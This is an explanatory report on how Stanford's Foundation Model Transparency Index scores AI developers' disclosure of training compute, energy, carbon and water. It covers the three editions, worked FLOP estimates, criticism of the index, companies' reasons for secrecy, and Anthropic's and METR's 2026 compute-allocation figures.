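# Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index and how it scores compute disclosure

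## What the index is and what counts as disclosing compute

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard for companies that build large AI models. A team led from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) checks what each company has made public against 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. A company gets 1 for an indicator if its disclosure meets a stated standard and 0 if not. The team has published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The compute subdomain is the group of indicators that covers the computing power, hardware and energy used for a model, and the environmental effects.

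A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind chatbots, that a developer trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, as it works through the data. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run, which produces the released model, so a figure for the model's compute can cover the final run alone or include the experiments too.

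In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) argued that social media platforms had told outsiders little about how they moderated content and shared user data, that this secrecy had led to harm, and that AI companies were going the same way. Their main example was the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI said it would give "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute" and several other matters. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a consistent measure of what each company disclosed and whether that changed over time. They borrowed the format from social science, where indexes such as the United Nations' Human Development Index are used to compare countries. They also conceded that companies can game any such measure.

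The index's team comes from Stanford, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton, and its advisory board includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Rishi Bommasani has led the project throughout. He also helped write the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so he takes part in the policy debate as well as scoring developers.

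### How a company gets its score

The team first chooses which companies to score. In 2023 it picked ten influential ones, aiming for a mix of startups and large companies, text and image models, and open and closed releases. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the team wrote to 23 developers for that year's edition, and seven agreed to take part. The team then added six that had not agreed (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) because it thought them too important to leave out. Among the companies that did not take part, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer and another said its staff were too busy.

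The index scores each company on one flagship model. In 2025 the participating companies chose theirs in consultation with the index team, based on the resources spent, the model's capabilities and its effect on society. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists o3 for OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 for Google and Llama 4 for Meta. The choice can affect a company's score because companies are often much more open about some models than others. OpenAI published its speech model Whisper along with many details about it, but none of that counted in 2023 because its flagship was GPT-4.

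Next comes the transparency report, the document that sets out, indicator by indicator, what the developer discloses. Who writes it has changed with every edition:

- In 2023 the team wrote all the reports, using only what companies had made public by September 15 of that year.
- In 2024 the companies wrote them. They could include facts they had never published before, which became public along with the report. On average they released something new on 16.6 indicators, and compute was one of the main areas.
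- In 2025 seven companies wrote their own, and the team wrote the other six from public sources.

For those six, the team also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of sources. It found much that the humans had missed about how companies distribute and police their models, but added almost nothing about the resources that go into a model, including compute. Wan and colleagues think this is because these facts appear in a few technical documents that somebody has to read closely.

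The mixture makes the 2025 scores hard to compare. On 59% of the indicators for data, compute and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points. This is partly because a company can disclose information that no search would find. But the companies that declined to write a report may also be more secretive, and there is some evidence for this. On six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable model weights, Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

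Two team members then score every indicator independently. In 2025 that meant 1,300 decisions, and the scorers agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in both earlier editions. The raw percentage overstates the reliability of the scoring a little, since two people will readily agree that a blank answer earns nothing. For 2023, Bommasani and colleagues also reported Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.67 out of a maximum of 1, a respectable result for this kind of work. When the scorers disagree, they discuss the indicator and settle on one score with a written reason.

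The company then sees its scores and can object. In 2023, when the evidence was frozen at the September date, eight of the ten companies contested some scores and gained 1.25 points on average. In 2025, companies could clarify or update their disclosures, and the average gain was 9.71 points. The team then adds up the points and publishes the total with the report and the reason for each score.

### From seven compute indicators to nine

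The 2023 and 2024 editions had seven compute indicators: compute usage, development duration, hardware, hardware owner, energy, carbon emissions and "broader environmental impact". Two of these had loose requirements. A developer could include or exclude experiments when reporting its compute usage, provided it said which. It could also earn the point for broader environmental impact with any meaningful discussion of environmental effects other than carbon emissions, even an incomplete one.

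The 2025 edition split compute usage into two indicators, one for the final training run and one for the total including research and development. It also replaced the general environmental discussion with a figure for water use and added an indicator on how a company divides compute among its own teams. Every company's report, including Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, contains the full specifications.

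| 2025 indicator | What earns the point | The team's example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, final training run | FLOP, covering all training stages, with the method of measurement | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute including R&D | The same, plus the experiments leading to the final run | 7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Duration | Calendar time and hardware-hours, with the type of hardware | 90 days, 4 × 10^4 H100 GPU-days |
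| Hardware | Number and type of chips | 1,000 NVIDIA H100s |
| Provider | Whose machines they were | Google Cloud Platform |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours (MWh), with method | 1 × 10^4 MWh |
| Carbon | Tons of CO2, with method | 5 × 10^3 tons |
| Water | Megaliters, with method | 20 megaliters |
| Internal allocation | Compute for each team involved | Pre-training 60%, safety 15%, and so on |

The examples only show the format. They could not all describe the same model, because 4 × 10^4 GPU-days spread over 90 days is about 440 chips, well short of 1,000.

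Each number in the table needs only one significant figure. If a developer reports "5 × 10^25 FLOP", the true figure should lie between 4.5 and 5.5 × 10^25. The developer is allowed to estimate this figure rather than measure it.

A developer that publishes its FLOP count can derive most of the environmental figures from it with little extra work, as the team does in its examples. The team divides 5 × 10^25 FLOP by 3.74 × 10^21 FLOP per MWh to get about 13,000 MWh. Multiplying that by an American average of 0.375 tons of CO2 per MWh gives about 5,000 tons, and multiplying it by 1.8 megaliters per 1,000 MWh gives roughly 20 megaliters of water.

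The first of those conversion factors, for NVIDIA's A100 chip, overstates the chip's efficiency because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, an A100 running at full speed and its rated 400 watts manages about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP per MWh, and chips in real training runs do not reach full speed. A developer that copied the example would probably understate its energy use by a wide margin and still earn the point. The index scores disclosure and largely leaves readers to judge accuracy from the stated method.

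### Hard cases

A developer can earn some of these points without giving a number. Many companies train on rented machines, and only the cloud provider knows how much electricity or water those machines used. Since 2025, a developer in that position gets the point for energy, carbon or water if it says what information it lacks and why. Wan and colleagues add that the developer should name the party that holds the information. They generally accept a contract forbidding disclosure as a reason if the developer is clear about the obligation.

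I think the rule is defensible on its own terms, since it tells a regulator or a journalist whom to ask next.

Under this exemption, a score of 1 for energy does not prove that an energy figure exists. The exemption has limits. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, wrote in 2025 that its compute providers have sustainability and carbon-offset programs, but it earned no environmental points. The two FLOP indicators have no such exemption, which is reasonable because a developer can estimate FLOP from facts about its own model.

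Meta, by contrast, published specific numbers but mostly got zeros for them. Its model card for Llama 4 reports 7.38 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100 chips (the hours each chip ran, added up over all the chips). The scorers gave no point for compute because the figure is not in FLOP. They gave none for duration because Meta left out the calendar time, and none for hardware because it left out the number of chips.

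Wan and colleagues list Meta's hardware answer as a partial regression because Meta disclosed both type and amount in 2024 ("16000 NVIDIA A100s") but only the type in 2025. That is fair on hardware, since 7.38 million GPU-hours could be 10,000 chips for a month or 30,000 chips for ten days. However, GPU-hours are more useful than a chip count for estimating training compute, because a chip count is no help unless the reader also knows how long the chips ran.

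The energy score is harder to defend. Meta gave the power of each chip, 700 watts, and the scorers objected that watts do not measure energy. That is correct, but multiplying 700 watts by 7.38 million hours gives about 5,200 MWh. Meta also got a point for reporting 1,999 tons of CO2. Dividing those tons by the energy gives 0.39 tons per MWh, very close to the American average in the team's own example, so Meta almost certainly calculated the carbon figure from the energy figure that the scorers rejected.

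### How much compute went into Llama 4

Anyone can turn Meta's GPU-hours into an estimate of training compute:

training compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. NVIDIA rates the 700-watt H100 at about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Utilization is the share of that peak the chips achieve, which is reduced because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Meta's model card gives no utilization figure, so 40% is an assumption, with a plausible range of 30% to 50%. At 40%, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

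That total, which Meta calls "cumulative", combines the two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. The copy of the model card in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists 5.0 million GPU-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick.

| | GPU-hours | At 30% | At 40% | At 50% | Check from model size and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 5.0 million | 5.3 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^24 | 8.9 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
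| Maverick | 2.38 million | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Both | 7.38 million | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The last column is calculated with a separate rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word fragment or similar small piece of data). Two of the six are used to run the model forward and four to work out how to adjust it. Both Llama 4 models use 17 billion parameters at a time, and Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion.

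The check gives a lower figure than every estimate from GPU-hours. The two methods would agree if utilization were about 23% for Scout and 26% for Maverick. Perhaps Meta's chips were that inefficient, or the hours include failed and repeated work. The rule of thumb also leaves out some calculations, such as those for relating distant parts of a long text. Utilization of 40% may be too high an assumption, and an outsider can estimate each model's compute only to within a factor of about two.

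The scoring is also inconsistent in how it treats the two models. Stanford CRFM recorded 22 trillion tokens for the size of the training data, which is Maverick's figure alone, but 1,999 tons for carbon, which covers both models. Maverick's share of the carbon was 645 tons.

All of these sums leave out some compute. Meta's hours cover only pre-training, the long first stage, but the indicator requires every stage. Scout and Maverick were also trained partly on the outputs of a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta said was still in training when it announced the other two. The total excludes Behemoth's hours, and it is unclear whether a developer should count a teacher model's compute, because the specifications for the two FLOP indicators do not mention teacher models.

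Meta knows its own utilization and later training stages. The team accepts estimates if the developer explains the method, so one more line of arithmetic in the model card would probably have earned the point.

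## What developers have disclosed about compute since 2023

Compute disclosure rose sharply in 2024 and fell back in 2025, and so did the companies' total scores.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average total (out of 100) | Average compute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 17% |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 51% |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 26% |

A company's compute score is the share of compute indicators on which it earned the point. Changes in which companies the team scored account for much of both the rise and the fall. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, disclosure in 2025 had returned to roughly its level in the first edition.

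### The rise in 2024

In 2023 none of the ten companies earned the point for compute usage. Bommasani and colleagues awarded 12 compute points out of a possible 70, five of them for naming the owner of the hardware. Meta and Stability AI earned four points each. OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Hugging Face earned one each, and Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Amazon and Inflection earned none.

The average compute score tripled in the seven months after the first index. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, attribute much of this increase to information that companies had never published before. Six companies gave new information on compute usage, four on training time, four on energy, three on hardware, three on who owned the hardware and two on carbon emissions. Writer, an American company that sells language models to businesses, reported that it had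 trained its Palmyra-X model on 1,024 NVIDIA A100 chips for 74 days. According to the company, training took 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, used 812 MWh of energy and emitted 207 tons of CO2.

Writer also reported 910,000 GPU-hours, which conflicts with its other figures, because running 1,024 chips for 74 days takes 1.82 million. The larger number fits better. An A100 peaks at about 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 1.82 million hours at 40% utilization would produce 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching that total in 910,000 hours would require 80% utilization, far more than developers usually manage. The energy figure also fits the larger number better, as it implies about 446 watts per chip, slightly above the A100's rated 400 watts. Readers can detect this error only because Writer published several overlapping figures.

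The rise was also narrower than the average suggests. Eight developers appeared in both editions, and together they went from 11 compute points out of 56 to 24. Two of them account for nearly all of that gain:

- AI21 Labs went from zero points to six out of seven. The team scored the same model, Jurassic-2, both times, so this was new information about an old model.
- Hugging Face went from one point to seven, but with a different model. In 2023 the team scored BLOOMZ, which came out of a research collaboration called BigScience. In 2024 it scored StarCoder, a model for writing code from a similar project called BigCode, jointly with the software company ServiceNow.

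Anthropic and Meta gained a point each, Stability AI lost one, and Amazon, Google and OpenAI stayed where they were.

The rest of the increase came from newcomers. Adept, Aleph Alpha, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and Writer joined in 2024, and the published averages imply that they earned about 26 of their 42 possible compute points, or 62%. The eight returning developers earned 43%. Cohere and Inflection, which had one compute point between them in 2023, declined to take part in 2024. The 51% average covers only companies that volunteered to be scored.

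### The 2025 scores

In 2025 the team also scored companies that had not volunteered. The compute scores in Wan and colleagues range from everything to nothing.

| Company | Flagship model | Compute points (of 9) | Compute score | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 9 | 100% | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 9 | 100% | 72 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 44% | 32 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 2 | 22% | 66 |
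| Meta | Llama 4 | 2 | 22% | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 1 | 11% | 26 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 1 | 11% | 39 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 1 | 11% | 41 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 1 | 11% | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 0 | 0% | 46 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0 | 0% | 14 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 0 | 0% | 18 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0 | 0% | 35 |
| Average | | 2.3 | 26% | 41 |

(Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's total as 43 in one place and 46 in others, and Meta's as both 28 and 31. Only 46 and 31 produce their published average of 40.69.)

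A company's total score is a poor guide to how open it is about compute. Anthropic came fourth overall but scored no points on compute, while DeepSeek came eighth overall and third on compute.

The 26% average depends heavily on two companies and one easy indicator. IBM and Writer earned 18 of the 30 points. Of the other 12, seven are for naming the compute provider. Nine companies in all earned that point, and seven of those nine did so by saying that they own their machines. On the remaining indicators, the 11 companies other than IBM and Writer earned 5 of a possible 88 points. DeepSeek earned three of these, for training time, hardware and the division of compute among its teams. Meta earned one for carbon, and AI21 Labs earned one for hardware.

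IBM and Writer are the only companies with a point for disclosing FLOP, energy or water. Some other companies now publish the environmental impact of an average prompt instead. Wan and colleagues object that this figure leaves out training, and that nobody can calculate a total from it because most companies do not disclose how much people use their models.

IBM and Writer also had much less to reveal than the largest developers. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own model at $7 million to $8 million. GPT-4 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bommasani and colleagues in 2023. It is encouraging that both companies could answer every compute question, but they have not shown that a company spending fifty times as much would find it as easy.

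IBM reported spending $4 million on data processing, $2 million on trial runs to choose the training settings, $2 million on the final pre-training run, and $2 million on later training stages and the experiments for them. The final pre-training run, which is what most people mean when they ask what a model cost, was a fifth of the budget. A FLOP count for that run alone would have missed much of the computing, which is a good reason for the 2025 edition to cover experiments separately.

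### Companies that now say less

Some companies disclosed more in 2024 than in 2025. AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP, 570 to 760 MWh and 200 to 300 tons of CO2 for Jurassic-2, but gave none of these figures for Jamba 1.6, its 2025 flagship. Its hardware answer also became vaguer, though it still received the point. In 2024 the company listed 768 NVIDIA A100s and 2,048 Google TPUv4 chips. In 2025 it reported using about 1,500 processors of three types, split roughly 60:40 between NVIDIA and Google.

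OpenAI earned its only compute point in 2024 by naming Microsoft Azure as its provider, but it named no provider in 2025. Mistral's flagship changed from an open-weight model, Mistral 7B, in 2024 to a closed one in 2025. Over the same period, the company lost all 15 of its points for disclosing the resources behind its model, a category that covers data and training methods as well as compute.

None of these companies withdrew a figure it had published. AI21's numbers for Jurassic-2 are still public, but the company has since replaced that model. Figures for old models quickly become less useful for tracking how much compute AI development uses.

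### The largest models and Epoch AI's estimates

Wan and colleagues report that the models thought to have used the most compute are the ones whose developers disclose the least about it. The scores are broadly consistent with this, since OpenAI and Anthropic have no compute points and Google and xAI have only the provider point. But Midjourney and Mistral, which are much smaller companies, also have no compute points.

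The ranking of models by compute comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of AI models and independently estimates their training compute. The accuracy of these estimates depends on what the developer has published. If the developer gives GPU-hours, or the model size and amount of training data, anyone can estimate compute with simple arithmetic, as with Llama 4, where the estimate is good to within a factor of about two. For closed models, Epoch AI often has much less information, and its least certain figures may be wrong by a factor of up to 30. With that margin, an estimate of 10^26 FLOP could mean anything from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. That may be precise enough to distinguish a frontier model from a small one, but it is too imprecise to show which of two frontier models used more compute.

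In 2026, Epoch AI has no FLOP estimate for most recent frontier models. Even a perfect estimate for a released model would leave out the compute used for experiments, how the company divided its machines among teams, and how much water the data center used. Only the developer, or in some cases its cloud provider, has those numbers.

### How far the editions can be compared

The safest comparison follows the same companies. Six of them appear in all three editions, and their compute points look like this:

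| Company | 2023 (of 7) | 2024 (of 7) | 2025 (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All six | 6 of 42 (14%) | 14 of 42 (33%) | 6 of 54 (11%) |

AI21 Labs accounted for six of the eight compute points gained in 2024 and four of the eight lost in 2025. Of the other five companies, only Meta ever earned more than one compute point in an edition.

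Difficult new questions about experiments and internal compute allocation also lower the scores in the 2025 column a little. All three editions cover six topics: the model's FLOP, training time, hardware, who owned or provided that hardware, energy and carbon. On these, the six companies earned 6 of 36 points in both 2023 and 2025.

Even this comparison is imperfect because the standards changed. Meta earned points for training time and energy in 2023 and lost both in 2025, yet its model cards for Llama 2 and Llama 4 both reported GPU-hours, the power of each chip and carbon emissions. Meta seems to have lost these points because the scoring got stricter. Only 9 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition are unchanged from 2024.

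In 2025, reports that companies wrote themselves had an average total score of 54, compared with 25 for those the index team wrote. On the project page, Bommasani and colleagues say that 74% of the companies they contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

The gap looks even wider on compute, where companies that wrote their own reports earned 38% of the points and those that refused earned 11%, but IBM and Writer account for almost all of the difference. The other five companies that wrote reports earned only 13%. Three of them, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, earned two compute points between them. Since these companies reported on themselves, their low scores were plainly not due to the Index team failing to find the information.

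Another weakness is that companies chose their own flagship model for the 2024 edition, following the team's guidance. Bommasani and colleagues concede that a company might pick its most transparent model, and they could not check what a company was running internally.

### EleutherAI's criticism

Within days of the index's launch, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) published a long rebuttal, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds open models. They argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product rather than how transparent it is. They acknowledged that they had a stake because they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. They rescored BLOOMZ at 85, compared with the index team's 53.

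One of EleutherAI's complaints is that the Index team gave BLOOMZ a zero on the compute indicator for hardware owner, although the paper linked at the start of the model's documentation names the owner. Correcting this would raise the 2023 compute average from 17% to 19%, which changes nothing important. The mistake is still awkward because the process had two scorers and let developers respond to their scores.

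Since 2024, companies have been able to point the team to the evidence themselves, which should make this kind of error rarer. The drawback is that, under the 2024 rules, Bommasani and colleagues scored an indicator as zero if the company did not claim it. In 2023, the team had several times given points for documents that the company had not thought sufficient.

Lambert and colleagues also objected that the energy and carbon questions penalize smaller companies that rent their machines. The 2025 exemption for such companies fixed this. Wan and colleagues credit the change to conversations with companies and do not mention the critique, but they thank Nathan Lambert, its first author, for reviewing the new indicators.

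The critics' larger worry was that the index would become a "pay-to-win game", in which big companies hire people to write documents that satisfy the indicators. This is a fair concern about indicators that require a policy or a description, but it applies less to compute, where most of the points require a number. Big companies also have not made that effort on compute so far. Wan and colleagues found that, excluding the provider indicator, established technology firms earned 18.8% of the compute points in 2025 and startups earned 21.4%.

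The index team has been less flexible about what a company must state explicitly. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to mark researchers down for not stating what everybody already knew. The 2024 edition kept the rule, so a developer that trains on its own machines has to say so to earn the point, even if it is obvious. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the rule lets another scorer reach the same result without guessing. That seems right for a public scorecard, but it means a zero can reflect an omission nobody cares about.

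The objection to the index's weighting has held up best. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 48, even though OpenAI had said almost nothing about how it built the model. The critics counted only three points out of 100 for releasing a model's parameters and training data, which they consider the foundation of transparency. The index team replied that releasing the parameters helps a developer on six indicators. Lambert and colleagues answered that OpenAI had earned five of those six for GPT-4 without releasing anything.

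Compute accounts for nine of the 100 points in the 2025 edition of the index, so a company that discloses nothing about it can still score 91.

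## Why most developers withhold compute figures

Half of the 14 developers that wrote a report for the index in 2024 did not write one in 2025, and no new developers took their place. Wan and colleagues report that 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined, and that Stability AI and Zhipu AI never replied.

The reasons companies gave for declining had little to do with compute. One said it was too busy, another said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and a third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses. But the index's three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

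Wan and colleagues suggest that companies deliberately withhold compute figures because they have invested so much in compute that they see it as a competitive advantage. They also report that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some information.

### What a rival could learn from a FLOP count

The trade-secret argument goes roughly like this:

1. A rival that knows a model's training compute and the amount of training data can work out the model's size.
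2. Size, together with whatever the developer has said about architecture and data, gives away much of the design and what the model costs to run.
3. The rival can then copy the design or undercut the price, while the public gains little from the number.
4. So the developer should keep the number private.

The first step is correct as arithmetic. Since training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the number of parameters is about the compute divided by 6 × tokens. Take the 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP that AI21 Labs reported for Jurassic-2. That total is compatible with very different models:

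| If the training data was | The model has about |
|---|---|
| 0.3 trillion tokens | 333 billion parameters |
| 0.6 trillion tokens | 167 billion parameters |
| 1.2 trillion tokens | 83 billion parameters |
| 2.4 trillion tokens | 42 billion parameters |

A rival that knew the token count could therefore estimate the model's size quite well, even from a rounded compute figure. If AI21 had reported only "6 × 10^23", as the index allows, a rival that knew the token count was 1.2 trillion could still work out that the model had between 76 and 90 billion parameters.

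Without the token count, the rival has to guess how the developer balanced model size against training data. A well-known rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which implies a 71-billion-parameter model for 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP. But many developers now train smaller models on far more data, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta used about 2,350 tokens for each parameter active at one time in Llama 4 Scout. At that ratio, the same compute would train a model with only 6.5 billion parameters, so the rival's guess could be off by a factor of ten.

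The inference is even weaker for many newer models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The rule of thumb counts only those parameters, so a FLOP count would not reveal a model's total size. For example, Scout and Maverick use the same number of parameters per token, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick has 400 billion.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces answers and learns from the ones that score well, also complicates the calculation. Producing an answer takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, rather than the 6 used for training. The index uses one total for all stages, and an outsider cannot tell how much of it went to each.

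The second step in the argument assumes that the rival has the other information it needs, which it lacks for most closed models. Amazon, Google and OpenAI earned no points in 2025 for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, or for the size and makeup of their training data. A company that keeps this information private reveals little about a model's design by publishing one rounded compute total. This could change slightly because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

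For open-weight models, the argument fails for the opposite reason. Anyone can download the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta and count the parameters, and all three companies disclose how much data they used, so rivals can already multiply the two to estimate training compute. Yet none of the three earned a point for disclosing FLOP, which looks more like indifference than secrecy. Wan and colleagues similarly conclude that the market neither requires nor prevents disclosure, so the differences between companies are mostly a matter of choice.

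The trade-secret argument is stronger when it concerns efficiency rather than whether rivals could work out the model's size. Test scores are public, so a FLOP count would show how efficiently a developer turns compute into performance. A company that learned a rival had matched its best model with a third of the compute would know that a better method existed and was worth looking for, even if it had no idea what the method was. A figure rounded to one digit would be precise enough to show this.

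The value of that knowledge is hard to estimate and would fall as the model aged. But disclosing it is still a real disadvantage, mainly for the leading companies.

### Security

The security objection is weaker. A thief cannot use a FLOP count to find out where a model's parameters are stored or how to get at them. At most, the thief could learn which model was expensive to train, which could be guessed from the price or the test scores.

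If disclosing any compute indicator helps an attacker, it is probably the compute provider, because that identifies whose systems to attack. Companies are more open about this than about any other compute indicator, and Google is among those that earned the point.

Anthropic and Google also both earned the point for describing how they protect their models against theft. An attacker might want this information, but Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose it at the level of detail the index requires with little or no loss of security. Disclosing a rounded FLOP total seems no more dangerous.

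Companies sometimes use "security" more broadly, to mean that disclosure could help other developers build dangerous systems sooner. This is the trade-secret argument with a public-interest justification added. It deserves a serious answer when developers are withholding training methods. A single figure for total compute is much less useful to a developer trying to catch up, though it would show them roughly how large a budget they need.

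### Why IBM and Writer are different

IBM and Writer have shown that disclosure is possible, but they train much smaller models and sell to different customers, and both differences could mean they have less to lose by disclosing.

Reporting a FLOP count is no more work for a large model than for a small one, but keeping it secret is worth far more to a company spending billions. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, the $10 million that IBM spent on its Granite model would last a little over two hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Anthropic's figure covers the whole company and IBM's covers one model.

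IBM and Writer may also have more to gain. A business that builds a product on somebody else's model takes on some of the model's risks, and Wan and colleagues suggest it therefore wants more assurance than an ordinary chatbot user. IBM advertises its models with the line "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust."

This explanation works better for transparency in general than for compute. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned 21 of their 36 possible compute points (58%), while the other nine companies earned 9 of 81 (11%). But IBM and Writer earned 18 of those 21 points. The other two, AI21 Labs and Amazon, earned only 3 of 18 (17%). AI21 stopped giving its FLOP, energy and carbon figures while serving the same kind of customer, which suggests that business buyers were not insisting on them.

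### Comparing FLOP counts

Another objection is that companies count FLOP differently, so publishing the figures would mislead people. One technical difference arises because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. If they do this throughout training, the work rises from about 6 FLOP per parameter per token to about 8. A company that counts every operation would then report a third more compute for the same model than one that counts only the necessary operations.

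Companies also train at different numerical precisions. A chip can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so two models with equal FLOP counts may have needed different amounts of hardware.

These differences are small compared with the gaps between models. The estimate for the two Llama 4 models together is about 17 times AI21's figure for Jurassic-2, so an ambiguity of a third would not change which used more compute. Without disclosure, people have to rely on outside estimates, which for closed models can be wrong by far more than a third. The index also requires companies to explain how they calculated the number, which lets a careful reader adjust for some of the differences.

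The choice of which costs to include matters more. IBM spent only a fifth of its $10 million on the final pre-training run. Writer reported spending about $6 million on compute and $1.5 million on research and development, which Wan and colleagues interpret to mean that about 80% went to the final training run. Comparing only the final runs would make Writer's model look three times as expensive as IBM's, even though it cost less overall.

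A shared counting method would solve part of the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the largest AI companies support, has drawn one up. But IBM, Writer, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI were not members when the 2025 index came out. None of the five members that the index scored had earned a point for FLOP, so the lack of a common method was evidently not the only obstacle to disclosure.

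Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go much further. They want each company to log the chip type, hours and purpose of every computing job in a database. The company would then convert its use of different chips to a common scale and publish what share of its compute goes to making models more capable. They concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify an agreed slowdown in AI development, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

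Their proposal covers a whole company's compute rather than one model's training, so it would not replace a FLOP count. But it suggests that companies could make their compute figures comparable if they wanted to.

### What Anthropic published in 2026

Anthropic earned no compute points in the 2025 index, but in September 2026 it released some figures on how it uses compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called days earlier for the leading developers to coordinate on slowing down. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "compute is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D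 process" and could therefore be important in any such effort.

The numbers themselves are modest. The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports two of them, both for the week of July 13 to 20, 2026:

- About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research.
- The share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only the research and development that AI carried out.

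Anthropic says these estimates are conservative. They exclude work that makes models both safer and more capable, and the compute for the classifiers that screen for misuse. The company also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute used for safety is not a good measure of effort. The same is true of every developer.

IT之家 reports the percentages without a total, so readers cannot convert them into FLOP, chips or energy. The percentages also cover only one week, and the split could be quite different in a week when a large training run starts or ends. Under the index, developers earn a point for disclosing the compute used by each team that builds and releases the flagship model. A company-wide safety share would probably not earn that point, although it is more than Anthropic had disclosed before.

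Anthropic dropped a planned outside check of the split between capabilities and safety. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic ended that part of the work before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic has said it plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organizations to monitor measures like these, but for now the 6% figure is the company's own.

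*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's statement that Anthropic provided it with figures on training compute in each domain of Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The public could not have got this useful finding about compute from the index.

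METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

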